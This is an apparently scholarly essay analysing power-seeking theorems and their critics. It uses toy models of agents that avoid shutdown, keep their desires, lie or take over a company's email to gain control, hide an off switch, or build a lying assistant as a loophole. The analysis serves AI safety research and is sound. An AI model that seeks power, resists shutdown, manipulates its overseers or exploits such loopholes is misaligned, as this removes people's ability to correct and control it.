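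The advantage disappears for utility functions over action-observation histories, because the agent can send the same 4⁴⁹ sequences of commands after the fatal flip as after any other, even though commands sent after the fatal flip do nothing. Swapping the histories that begin with one flip for those that begin with another then pairs the functions one to one, so exactly as many variants strictly favor dying as strictly favor surviving. Turner concludes that optimal behavior for such functions would tend to look like random twitching, and connects this to Shah's policy-matching functions. He calls convergence strong for observation histories, moderate for state-based functions and nonexistent for action-observation histories, which he takes to suggest that convergence comes from caring about observations or states of the world.

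These results assume a world without chance. A commenter gave an example in which one flip also turns on an orange or purple light at random, while another randomly turns on a red, green or blue one. The proof doesn't work in this case because no swap of histories can turn a lottery over two histories into a lottery over three, and Turner agreed.

Another commenter pointed out a similar effect in chess programs, which usually look several moves ahead and score the positions they could reach. Beal and Smith found that even when programs score positions at random, the ones that look further ahead beat the ones that don't. With random scores, a program that looks only one move ahead picks a move at random. Programs that look further ahead tend to pick moves that leave them with many further moves, because a large set of positions is more likely than a small one to contain an extreme score. Having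 many moves available is usually good in chess.

### Off or on

A small example, not taken from Turner, lets us check his three results by hand. At step 1 an agent chooses "off" or "on". It then makes two choices between left and right. A screen shows each of these two choices as the agent makes it if the agent chose "on", and stays blank if it chose "off". We draw the utility of each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, so each outcome is equally likely to be the best.

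| What utility depends on | Outcomes after "on" | Outcomes after "off" | Chance that "on" is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation history | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Final state (the last screen) | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Action-observation history | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With ten later choices instead of two, the chance rises to 1,024/1,025 for observation histories but stays at 2/3 for final states and 1/2 for action-observation histories.

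The last row assumes that the agent keeps choosing left and right after it is off. "Off, left, right" and "off, right, left" then count as different histories, even though the screen is blank in both. If the record instead ends when the agent switches off, there is only one history after "off", and the chance that "on" is best goes back up to 4/5. Turner's assumption makes sense for a program that is still running but has lost its connection to the picture, but less sense for one that someone has stopped. So a utility function over action-observation histories can still favor avoiding shutdown, depending on whether shutdown ends the record.

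This doesn't extend to power in general. Suppose the agent stays on either way, but one first act gives it control of the office's email and the other doesn't. If the same number of acts is available at every later step, equally many action-observation histories follow each first act, so taking control is best with probability 1/2. That probability would be higher only if control of the email gave the agent more acts to choose from.

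We can also permute a utility function for a goal like honesty. Let "left" mean telling the truth and "right" mean lying, and score each observation history as minus the number of lies. The four histories after "on" score 0, −1, −1 and −2, and the blank history scores 0. The agent can stay honest either way, so it is indifferent between "on" and "off". These five scores can be assigned to the five histories in 30 ways. "On" is strictly better in 18 of them, the agent is indifferent in 12, and "off" is never strictly better.

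So the theorem holds, but the permuted variants aren't about honesty. One of them assigns −2 to the blank history, 0 to telling two truths or two lies, and −1 to telling one of each. An agent with this goal wants to be consistent and would make some effort to avoid being switched off. The theorem counts this variant equally with the original, although a developer who tried and failed to train an honest agent probably wouldn't get this one.

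### A log of everything the agent did

Although the count depends on how many states there are, Turner argued in a separate post that we can't get whatever result we like by describing the states differently. The number of states depends on what the game does and on how the agent encodes what it sees, which is a matter of fact once someone has built the agent. If we split Pac-Man's death into an enormous number of slightly different "game over" states, most reward functions would favor dying, but no real Pac-Man agent can tell apart that many ways of being dead.

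A commenter then asked about a salesperson-like chatbot whose state is all the text in the conversation so far. If that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, every sequence of messages leads to a different state, and the chatbot always has the same number of possible futures. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, all its states have the same power. Turner agreed and said most goals over such states don't favor any particular kind of message.

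The commenter thought this proved too much. We can take any environment and add a small device that records everything the agent does and affects nothing else. If the log is part of the state, the environment now branches evenly, like the chatbot's. It would be strange if adding this device got rid of the usual reasons to seek power.

Turner replied that adding the log does remove convergent goals for most goals over the enlarged states. But a goal carried over from the original environment doesn't depend on the log, which makes it very unusual among all the functions over the enlarged states. He also wrote that the goals people might want to give an agent are "generally very structured", so he still expected real agents to have convergent goals.

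He also pointed out that the log is "supernatural", because it keeps recording the agent's acts even after someone has blown the agent up, which a security camera wouldn't do. The commenter answered that the agent might only have lost control of its robot body, in which case a device could still detect what it chose. If physics is deterministic and reversible, the complete state of the world might already contain a log, since in principle one could work out every past act from the positions of all the atoms. In his work on histories, published after this exchange, Turner similarly noted that when the agent can see the whole state of a reversible world, the result is basically the same as for action-observation histories.

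The two of them mostly agreed about the mathematics. Turner's reply works well for an agent meant to earn money or clean rooms, because such an agent cares about the log only as a means. The reply is less help to someone who wants to apply the theorem to every agent by recasting its goal. An agent that won't lie cares about exactly what the log records, so the assumption that real goals ignore the log excludes that agent.

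### Whether simpler goals change the count

The commenter thought we should weight reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them, and that simpler ones are more likely. Someone else, commenting on Turner's work on histories, asked whether weighting by simplicity would undo the results. Shah first answered that it probably wouldn't change much. He suggested that for any function that doesn't favor power, one could build many that do, each only slightly more complicated, by adding an instruction to the original that swaps some numbers.

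The commenter who had proposed the action log found a mistake in Shah's argument. Suppose each extra bit in a function's shortest description halves its probability. If 1,024 permuted variants favor power, it takes ten bits to specify one of them, so each is only 1/1,024 as probable as the original function, which doesn't favor power. Together, the variants are then no more probable than the original. The description also has to include enough about the environment to find the right swaps, which the commenter thought would take well over 100 bits. So the argument doesn't show that the power-seeking variants are together even 1/2¹⁰⁰ as probable as the original.

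Shah retracted the claim. The commenter acknowledged that the variants could still be more probable than that, but counting variants alone doesn't show that what is true of most utility functions is also true of most simple ones.

For action-observation histories, Turner thought that favoring simple utility functions would change the numbers but not the conclusion. A function that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent takes a certain action at a certain step, and 0 to the rest, has a short description. We can write such a function for any action, including switching off, so favoring simple functions doesn't obviously favor staying on.

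### Dreamland and the grace of God

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises two objections to treating all of a reward function's variants alike. The first replaces shutdown, a single state the agent can't leave, with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other but can never get out, and every state is something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of whatever the agent could do elsewhere. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favor going to Dreamland.

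If we accept this result, a developer can easily solve the problem of shutdown by offering the agent Dreamland instead. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the response that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and would value them about equally. But then we can no longer judge how attractive Dreamland is by its number of states, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on such numbers.

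In the off/on example, the probability that an option is best depends heavily on which outcomes the agent values equally. Suppose "on" still leads to two final states, but "off" now leads to a choice of ten sheep to count. If all 12 utilities are independent, "off" is best with a probability of 10/12, or 5/6. If the agent values all ten sheep equally, there are only three values to compare, and the probability falls to 1/3. The probability for "on" can fall in the same way. Under observation histories, "on" was best with a probability of 4/5 because the agent cared separately about each of the four later histories. If it values all four equally, the probability is 1/2.

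Turner's answer about Pac-Man's many deaths doesn't resolve this problem. Someone could build Dreamland, and an agent could encode each sheep as a separate state, but we can't tell from the number of states whether the agent would care which sheep it counted.

Thorstad's other objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from permuted variants of its utility function, because the agent acts on the values it has. The theorem might still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values, but Thorstad doubts that it could. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him think that robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible. Such people may exist, but Thorstad thinks it isn't just luck that he is not one of them.

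Nobody thinks he is more likely to be a criminal because there are more crimes to choose from, even though adding crimes raises the share of assignments that favor one. With robbery as the only crime, one of the two ways to assign the numbers favors it. If he could also blackmail the lady, at −150, or murder her, at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers favor a crime. Thorstad says an agent with a decent ability to learn values, trained in a reasonably well-chosen environment, is in a similar position.

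Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They write that some variants may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. So they disagree with Thorstad mainly about how well training works. I can't see how the theorem could help settle that, since it doesn't model training. Thorstad concludes, citing similar work by Gallow, that the argument about power needs more substantive assumptions about what agents want and how they learn.

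### Goals that a developer can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a setting and produces a decision, not only optimal agents. The setting could be a utility function, or the reward function that a developer uses in training. The procedure is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some swap turns every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B. If there are *n* such swaps and they all give different settings, then within each group of permuted variants at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A.

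The agent doesn't have to be optimal. In Pac-Man, the four-out-of-six result also holds for an agent that always picks the worst outcome, because minimizing a function is the same as maximizing its negative. Similar results hold for an agent that picks at random among outcomes that are good enough. They don't hold for an agent that runs into the ghost whatever its utility function is.

The criterion therefore removes one unrealistic assumption, but we still have to decide what the settings assign numbers to. The paper illustrates this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with five possible first moves. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the setting assigns a reward to each first move, four out of five variants (when the rewards all differ) favor something other than climbing down, so most of them get the player killed. If the setting instead assigns rewards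 to later outcomes, then by the same counting argument most variants favor climbing down.

In the off/on example, swapping the first act can retarget a utility function over action-observation histories from "off" to "on". The same swap retargets it from "on" to "off", so there is no tendency either way. Turner and Tadepalli list cases where their results are less worrying, including that of an agent retargetable only over acts.

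The swapped setting must also be possible. Suppose a developer can choose which statements an agent must not make, and the agent's utility is minus the number of forbidden statements it makes. An agent that is off makes no statements, so it gets the top score of 0 whichever statements are forbidden. No possible setting makes "on" strictly better, so there is no tendency to stay on. We could write down a utility function that assigns −2 to being off, but this developer can't give it to the agent.

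Turner and Tadepalli give a reason to focus on outcomes. A training method is useful if developers can use it for many tasks, which requires being able to redirect the agent from one outcome to another. In Montezuma's Revenge, an early method called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards could not get it to go anywhere else. A method that explores a few more rooms can be redirected. If a key in the first room has a higher reward than a sword further on, the agent stays to collect the key, and if the rewards are swapped, it goes for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive methods will be more retargetable, and that training with them will eventually tend to produce agents that seek power.

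Retargetability is a better reason to expect power-seeking than a count of all utility functions, because it concerns what developers want to be able to do. But it applies mainly to an agent's tasks. A company might want to redirect its office agent from writing reports to sending invoices, but it would have little use for a training method that could just as easily redirect the agent's refusal to lie. So retargetability supports the argument about power for promotional goals, which were already the easier case, much more than for constraints.

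### Turner's own verdict

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his work on histories, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment." He no longer thought that a reward function describes a trained agent's goal. In most training, rewards change the agent's network, making some behavior more likely and other behavior less likely. An agent rewarded for finishing reports needn't care about rewards, or even reports. Real agents also don't follow optimal policies. He recommended the paper on retargetability as more realistic about rewards.

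He objects to treating reward functions as goals, which leaves open whether we can learn something from the theorems about goals that an agent really has. In another comment, he granted that they have interesting implications for utility functions inside an agent, defined over whatever the agent represents when it plans. To apply them to a particular agent, we would then need to know whether it plans in terms of what the world will be like or what the agent will have done.

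## Which recast goals favor gaining power

We learn little about an agent by counting utility functions if we already know its goal. For the office agent, we can write down the goal and check whether accepting or declining an offer of power scores higher.

### Control of the company's email

Suppose the agent could control the company's email for a year and hold back every message that contains a lie. This would prevent 1,000 lies by its colleagues. In one case, the agent can get control only by lying once to the administrator, for example by saying it needs her password to make a backup. In the other, it can tell her truthfully what it wants to do, and she will agree.

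U1 counts everyone's lies, U2 counts only the agent's own, and U3 counts only the lies it tells now. In the table's third row, having control would also let the agent cancel an update that would otherwise make it tell five lies next month.

| | Price is one lie: take, decline | Choice | Honest request: take, decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | −1, −1,000 | take | 0, −1,000 | take |
| U2 | −1, 0 | decline | 0, 0 | either |
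| U2, with the update | −1, −5 | take | 0, −5 | take |
| U3 for now | −1, 0 | decline | 0, 0 | either |

U1 favors control in both versions. The agent would tell the lie for any chance of getting control above one in a thousand. It would also go beyond email, since people lie on the phone and in meetings too, and the score keeps rising until nobody lies.

U2 favors control only when something threatens the agent's own honesty, and even then control may not be the best option. If the update still has a 1% chance of getting through when the agent has control, the agent can expect to tell 0.05 lies. If it asks the administrator to switch it off permanently, it will tell none, so an agent with no other goal would do that instead.

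Under the single function that penalizes later lies less, an agent that would never lie to get power can still have a reason to seek it by other means, to protect its own later honesty. If the penalty is 1 for a lie now and 0.1 for a lie next month, the five lies carry a total penalty of 0.5. The agent won't lie now to prevent them, but it will ask for control honestly.

U3 gives the agent no reason to take control and no reason to refuse control it can get honestly. In a comment on his post *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes describes the simplest goal of this kind, not turning left at this moment. This goal ranks all histories in which the agent turns left at that moment equally low and all others equally high. The higher-ranked histories include some in which the agent later runs the company and some in which the company scraps it tomorrow.

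Any other goal the agent has will therefore decide whether it seeks control. Suppose each report it writes earns one point and each lie it tells now loses it 1,000 points. If control of the email would let it write 100 more reports, it will ask for control but won't lie to get it. If control would leave it time for 20 fewer reports, it won't ask. Its choices would be the same even if a report were worth only a millionth of a point, because U3 assigns the same utility to having control and not having it.

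An agent like this has a reason to look for ways to get what it wants without breaking the rule. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 post by Byrnes, one participant argued that the same is true of any agent with a constraint and other goals. The agent would see what we might call loopholes as clever plans. The office agent could tell the administrator only true things and still leave her with a false impression, or it could build an assistant that lies to her, since U3 doesn't count the assistant's lies.

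The same participant pointed out that an AI averse to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor that shares the aversion, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive will want its successor to want that too. Byrnes answered that people have a notion of responsibility that covers such cases. If he built a robot to murder you, he would be a bad friend even though he didn't pull the trigger. He wasn't sure this notion was free of loopholes.

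### Twitching as often as possible

As with the robot on the table, whether a recast goal favors power can depend on whether it rewards an act or penalizes failing to do it. Suppose a robot twitches at every step and its battery lasts ten steps. It could use the first step to plug in a second battery and then run until step 100.

Two different utility functions fit a robot that twitches all day, as long as nobody offers it a spare battery. If the robot's utility is the number of times it twitches, ignoring the battery scores 10 and plugging it in scores 99, so the robot plugs it in. The robot could also use a third battery, and a guard to keep people from unplugging it. If its utility is instead minus the number of steps at which it is running and doesn't twitch, ignoring the battery scores 0 and plugging it in scores −1, so the robot ignores the battery.

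A designer could make the same mistake with honesty. An agent that gains a point for each true statement and an agent that loses a point for each lie will both choose the truth when they have to say either something true or something false. But the first agent also has a reason to stay switched on and run many copies of itself, because it can earn more points by repeating simple truths such as 2 + 2 = 4.

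A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* pointed out that code written to make a robot wiggle its arm most likely wouldn't search over possible actions. A robot without such a search will ignore a battery because it never compares having one with not having one.

### Keeping someone else in power

Unlike honesty and twitching, which are about the agent's own acts, the main example in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* is a goal about other people, that "the humans will remain in control". Byrnes contrasts it with the goal that humans ultimately wind up in control, which an AI could achieve by taking power from them now and giving it back much later. In the *Foom & Doom 2* comments, he imagines an AI that wants him to have power in the end. Its best plan might be to imprison him somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and then hand it over. If the AI wanted him to keep power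 continuously, this plan would fail as soon as it imprisoned him.

The protection this gives depends on how the agent scores the time in between. Suppose a woman runs a company, and each year a rival has a 5% chance of removing her for good. The agent can leave her in charge, or it can take over the company now, spend nine years making it safe from rivals, and then give it back to her permanently, which has a 99% chance of working.

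| What the agent maximizes | Leave her in charge | Take over, then give it back |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is in charge after 10 years | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Her expected years in charge, out of 10 | 7.6 | 0.99 |
| Her expected years in charge, out of 100 | 18.9 | 90.1 |
| Chance that she is in charge for all 10 years | 0.60 | 0 |
| Chance that she is in charge for all 100 years | 0.006 | 0 |

An agent that cares only about whether she is in charge at the end takes over. An agent that counts her years in charge leaves her alone if it plans ten years ahead, but takes over if it plans a century ahead, because nine years out of power are then a small loss. Only the goal that she never loses power rules out a takeover over both periods.

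Even that goal gives the agent a use for power. If it controlled the building's locks and the company's bank accounts, under her orders, it might cut the yearly risk from 5% to 1%. That would raise her chance of staying in charge for all ten years from 60% to 90%. So the agent has a reason to gain power over her rivals, though not over her. Byrnes makes this point more cautiously, saying that wanting the world to keep a certain property doesn't imply every aspect of instrumental convergence at full strength.

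The goal also gives the agent no reason to help her get the company back if the rival removes her for even a single day, because every plan scores 0 from then on.

These functions depend only on who is in charge at each moment, not on what the agent does, so they are state-based and, in the terms used here, promotional. Byrnes puts "remain in control" in a different class from preferences about future states because the moments during a plan count as well as the moments after it. One commenter didn't see why this wasn't simply a preference that humans be in control at all future times. Another said in 2025 that they would still call such preferences consequentialist, because the consequences mainly determine what the agent does. The table supports both commenters, since the agent in it chooses purely by results.

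Obedience to an off switch is harder to recast. Byrnes described wanting, most of all, not to press the switch. If he did press it, he wanted the AI to turn off rather than keep running. That ranking is reasonable for a person, but the commenter pointed out that an AI with preferences about whether someone presses the switch has an incentive to manipulate that person. An AI with this ranking could get its favorite outcome by hiding the switch. The commenter thought we really want the AI to turn off *because* someone tried to press the switch, and that a list of what happened doesn't capture this.

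Byrnes then suggested scoring whole histories by how corrigible the AI is in them, meaning how far it lets people switch it off or change its goals. Histories in which it disables its off switch or manipulates people would score badly. This removes the reason to hide the switch, but only because the function now depends on how the AI behaved. The commenter also worried about self-reference, because a history that includes the AI's reasoning also includes its search for the best history.

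### Agents that care about acts and outcomes

Byrnes thinks a designer can combine the two kinds of goal. He sketches an AI that scores each possible plan on how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips, and on how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. It then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. A plan to rewrite itself without the human-control score would do badly on that score, so the AI wouldn't deliberately choose it.

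A commenter asked how exactly the AI would combine the scores. If it gives enough weight to human control to be safe, does it become useless? Here are three plans with made-up scores between 0 and 1:

| Plan | Paperclips | Human control | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before each step | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Take over the factories | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Take over everything | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

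With a simple average, the AI asks first. If paperclips get 70% of the weight, asking scores 0.51, taking over the factories scores 0.68 and taking over everything scores 0.70, so the AI takes over everything. Multiplying the scores makes the AI prefer taking over the factories to asking, even though any plan that leaves humans with no control gets 0. The commenter suspected that any formula of this kind would rank some bad plans near the top, and that an AI powerful enough to be useful would find them.

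Byrnes agreed that he had no formula. He meant to rebut the claim that no such design could work, and by 2025 he had become somewhat more skeptical of the approach. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that, without some conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals ruthlessly and won't care whether people live or die. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers a more hopeful view, arguing that we don't need AI systems whose long-term consequentialist motivations we would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. On this view, a bad plan near the top of the ranking matters less if the AI doesn't search hard enough to find it.

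People have mixed goals too. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about states. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

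A strong enough second goal can clearly outweigh the usefulness of power. It is harder to say how often this would happen if we don't know what the agent wants.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney considers a "random agent" that maximizes expected utility but whose utility function is almost entirely unknown. He assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same assignment with some of the utilities swapped, and that no range of utilities has probability zero. The agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and it chooses at random when two options tie.

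Tarsney's agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between. Each strategy it could follow gives every final outcome some probability, and he calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from. "Larger" can mean at least four things, and Tarsney proves a result for each:

| How the powerful option's lotteries relate to the other option's | How likely a random agent is to choose power |
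|---|---|
| Inclusion: they include all of them and at least one more | more likely than not |
| Interiority: they extend beyond them in every direction | certain |
| Inclusion after swapping some outcomes | at least 50% |
| Interiority after swapping some outcomes | more likely than not |

With inclusion, the agent can do at least as well by choosing power, and for some utility functions it can do better. Under interiority, a stronger condition, the agent could use its power to improve any lottery it could get from the other option by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Money or computing power might come close to giving an agent this ability.

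Swapping outcomes weakens the result. Suppose that going up leads to outcomes A, B and C with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and another with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power in the third sense. But agents go up if they prefer A and down if they prefer B. The extra lottery only helps agents that were going down anyway, so going up and going down are equally likely.

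Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 has an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 has an expected utility of 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent values.

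He thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximizes expected utility over those outcomes. If future AI agents instead live in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want, we may learn little from the results.

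### When outcomes record the act

Recasting a constraint usually requires outcomes that record what the agent did, and this changes which of Tarsney's results apply. Suppose the office agent can accept or decline control of the email. Every history that follows includes the agent's choice, so the two options have no outcomes in common. Neither option's lotteries can then include the other's, so the first two relations in the table never hold.

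The relations that allow swaps can still hold, because a swap can exchange a history in which the agent accepted for one in which it declined. Whether the fourth relation can hold depends on how we read interiority. Tarsney's general definition requires that the powerful option be able to shift probability toward any outcome, which it can't do if some outcomes record the other act. But an example in his proof includes only the outcomes that the powerful option can reach, and on that reading the fourth relation can hold too.

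This affects Tarsney's argument about survival. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and he suggests that, with some idealization, a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival would then give the agent that lottery and others. But if outcomes record the agent's acts, being dead and deliberately doing nothing are different outcomes, and an agent could prefer either.

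Absolute power also becomes impossible, because an agent that has lied its way into control of the whole company can't bring about a history in which it never lied. Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. For most goals, an agent could come close enough that the difference wouldn't matter, but an agent with a goal of honesty wants exactly the history that its lies have ruled out.

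Swaps alone give the same numbers as the off/on example. Ignoring ties, a random agent accepts with probability 4/5 if declining leads to one history and accepting leads to four, and with probability 1/2 if each leads to four.

### Liking or disliking power itself

At the end of his paper, Tarsney considers agents with preferences about their own actions. Such an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, so we could never be certain it would choose the powerful option. But if we know nothing about its basic preferences, he finds it natural to suppose that an aversion to power-seeking is as likely as an attraction to it. The two might then cancel out, leaving agents more likely on balance to choose power. He says a full investigation would need a separate paper.

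His existing results don't settle the matter, because they assume that swapping any outcome for any other doesn't change how likely the utility function is. An attitude toward accepting control raises or lowers the utilities of all the histories that follow accepting but doesn't change the utility of the one that follows declining, so the five histories are no longer interchangeable.

We can calculate what happens in a simple case where one outcome follows declining and four follow accepting. Each of the five utilities is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. (Tarsney mentions that one could work out exact probabilities for uniform utilities, but leaves this for future research.) Then, with equal probability, we either add a bonus of *s* to the utilities of all four outcomes that follow accepting or subtract a penalty of *s* from all four.

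For *s* between 0 and 1, the agent accepts with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)⁵/5 if it gets the bonus and 4/5 − *s* + *s*⁵/5 if it gets the penalty. To derive the second formula, let *m* be the highest of the four utilities before the penalty, which has density 4*m*³. The agent accepts if the utility of declining is below *m* − *s*. The probability of this is *m* − *s* when *m* is above *s* and 0 otherwise. Integrating (*m* − *s*) × 4*m*³ from *s* to 1 gives the formula.

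| Size of bonus or penalty | Accepts, with bonus | Accepts, with penalty | Accepts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Tarsney's suggestion is therefore right about the direction in this case. However large *s* is, the agent never becomes more likely to decline than to accept, because the best of four outcomes is more likely to outweigh a penalty than a single outcome is. But the tendency to choose power weakens as the agent cares more about the act, and it disappears once *s* is as large as the whole range of the other utilities.

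The result also depends on the bonus and the penalty being equally likely. If nine agents in ten have the aversion and *s* is 0.5, the probability that the agent accepts is only 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.31, or about 0.38. A developer who trains an agent to avoid power is trying to raise this proportion, so the assumption of ignorance may not hold for trained agents.

The same numbers describe an office agent that has other goals we don't know and loses *s* if it lies now. The penalty applies only to lying, so if the agent can get control by asking honestly, it takes control with a probability of 0.80. If getting control requires one lie, the probability falls to 0.31 when *s* is 0.5 and to zero when *s* is 1. An agent can therefore be almost completely unwilling to lie for power but still as likely as any random agent to take it honestly.

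### Random desires about worlds that include the act

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow also asks what an agent with random desires would do. He assigns a random number to each possible world and assumes that the worlds include the agent's act, so no world could come about through two different choices. He calls decisions that meet this condition "grand world" decisions and all others "small world" decisions.

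His reason is that real agents can care about what they do. Suppose an agent wants above all to calculate the digits of π, and could take a break to turn humanity's atoms into something more useful. We shouldn't assume it would want to interrupt its calculations.

This assumption affects several of his results. In a grand world decision, for any act, there are desires that make it the best one, just as for any policy, there is a policy-matching function that fits it. This can fail in a small world decision. For example, if an agent can choose any world for certain, no desires make it strictly better to leave the choice to chance. But if the description of a world includes how it came about, the agent may prefer chance because it would rather not know what is coming.

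Gallow also proves that in a grand world decision between *n* acts, an agent with random desires chooses each act with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This minimum is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four, however little power an act gives. In a small world decision, the probability can be zero.

Between two acts with no later choices, each is equally likely to have the higher expected utility, whether or not the worlds include the act. With three or more acts, and utilities drawn from the same normal distribution, grand worlds produce a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average of several random numbers, so it tends to be close to the middle and is less often the highest. In Gallow's illustration, the three acts have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of having the highest expected utility. He sees no reason to think that gaining resources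 or technology generally leaves less to chance, and a new technology might leave more.

When the agent has later choices to make, something closer to the argument about power applies again. For example, an agent might choose each day between taking that day's prize, which ends the game, and waiting for the next day's. If there are five prizes, and possible worlds differ only in the agent's choices and its prize, then waiting on the first day leads to four of the five possible worlds. The agent waits with a probability of 4/5, the same as in Tarsney's model when one option leads to one outcome and the other leads to four.

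Gallow finds a similar bias toward keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will choose between A and B, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose A. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of two worlds, A without the change or B without the change. If it changes them, it gets a third world, A with the change. When the utilities of these worlds are drawn independently, the best of the three is one without the change two times out of three, even though the agent may care about the change itself.

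But a bias toward having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it has many more plans that begin with roulette than with the safe option, so it is much more likely to play.

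Gallow draws each world's utility independently, so an agent's utilities for some worlds give no information about its utilities for the others. Each world includes the act that led to it, but his random agents rarely like or dislike an act regardless of its outcome. If 1,000 worlds follow accepting control, one follows declining, and nothing else is left to chance, a random agent declines with probability 1/1,001. If half of all agents have an aversion to accepting that outweighs everything else they care about, the probability of declining is at least 1/2, however many worlds follow accepting.

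## Limits on which utility functions count as goals

Turner's permuted variants and Gallow's random desires both come from enormous classes of utility functions, and most functions in those classes resemble no goal anyone has. An obvious response is to restrict the class. The restriction should exclude the twitching robot's policy-matching function, since otherwise every policy would still maximize some function in the class. It should allow the goal of not lying, because recasting was supposed to cover goals like that. Most of the remaining functions should also favor gaining power, since otherwise the restriction doesn't help the theorems.

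### Utility functions over states

The usual proposal is to count only utility functions over states as goals. How much this excludes depends on what a state contains. If the state includes a clock on the wall, every moment is a different state. A utility function can then give a robot one point for being wherever it was at 9:01, another for being wherever it was at 9:02, and so on, so that the robot's actual path gets the highest possible score. Shah doubted that the restriction would help unless states were very coarse and recorded only features that people care about.

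The restriction excludes many utility functions when states are coarse. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward. This kind of reward scores each step based on the current state, and possibly the act and the next state, but not on earlier history. It is less restrictive than a score for states alone because it can also depend on acts, but some tasks still can't be expressed with it.

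Their smallest counterexample has two states and two acts, and the task is to use each act in exactly one state. Keeping a promise has the same structure. Suppose that in the morning the office agent promises a client either a report or an invoice, that in the afternoon it writes one of them, and that the afternoon state doesn't record the promise. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for promising a report and an invoice, and *c* and *d* the rewards for writing them.

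| Promise | What it writes | Promise kept? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| report | report | yes | *a* + *c* |
| invoice | invoice | yes | *b* + *d* |
| report | invoice | no | *a* + *d* |
| invoice | report | no | *b* + *c* |

The rewards for the two ways of keeping the promise add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the rewards for the two ways of breaking it. So if both ways of keeping it are optimal, both ways of breaking it are too.

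We can fix this by recording the promise in a diary that counts as part of the state. But a complete diary turns every utility function over histories into one over states, so the restriction no longer rules anything out.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, 200 sets at a time, and in nearly all their settings some sets had no matching reward function.

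*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the set of best policies for some Markov reward if and only if it contains exactly the policies that always choose from some list of allowed acts in each state. The proof uses a reward of 0 for any allowed act and −1 for any other. This reward is a policy-matching function that can allow several acts in the same state.

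A ban on lying meets this condition if the state includes what the agent believes. So does the strict version, under which the agent won't lie now even to prevent five later lies of its own. Once the update forces the agent to lie, lying is its only available act, so the list has to allow it and the reward doesn't penalize it. But a robot that always jerks left also meets the condition. Requiring that rewards not depend on acts excludes the robot, but it also excludes honesty unless the state records who lied.

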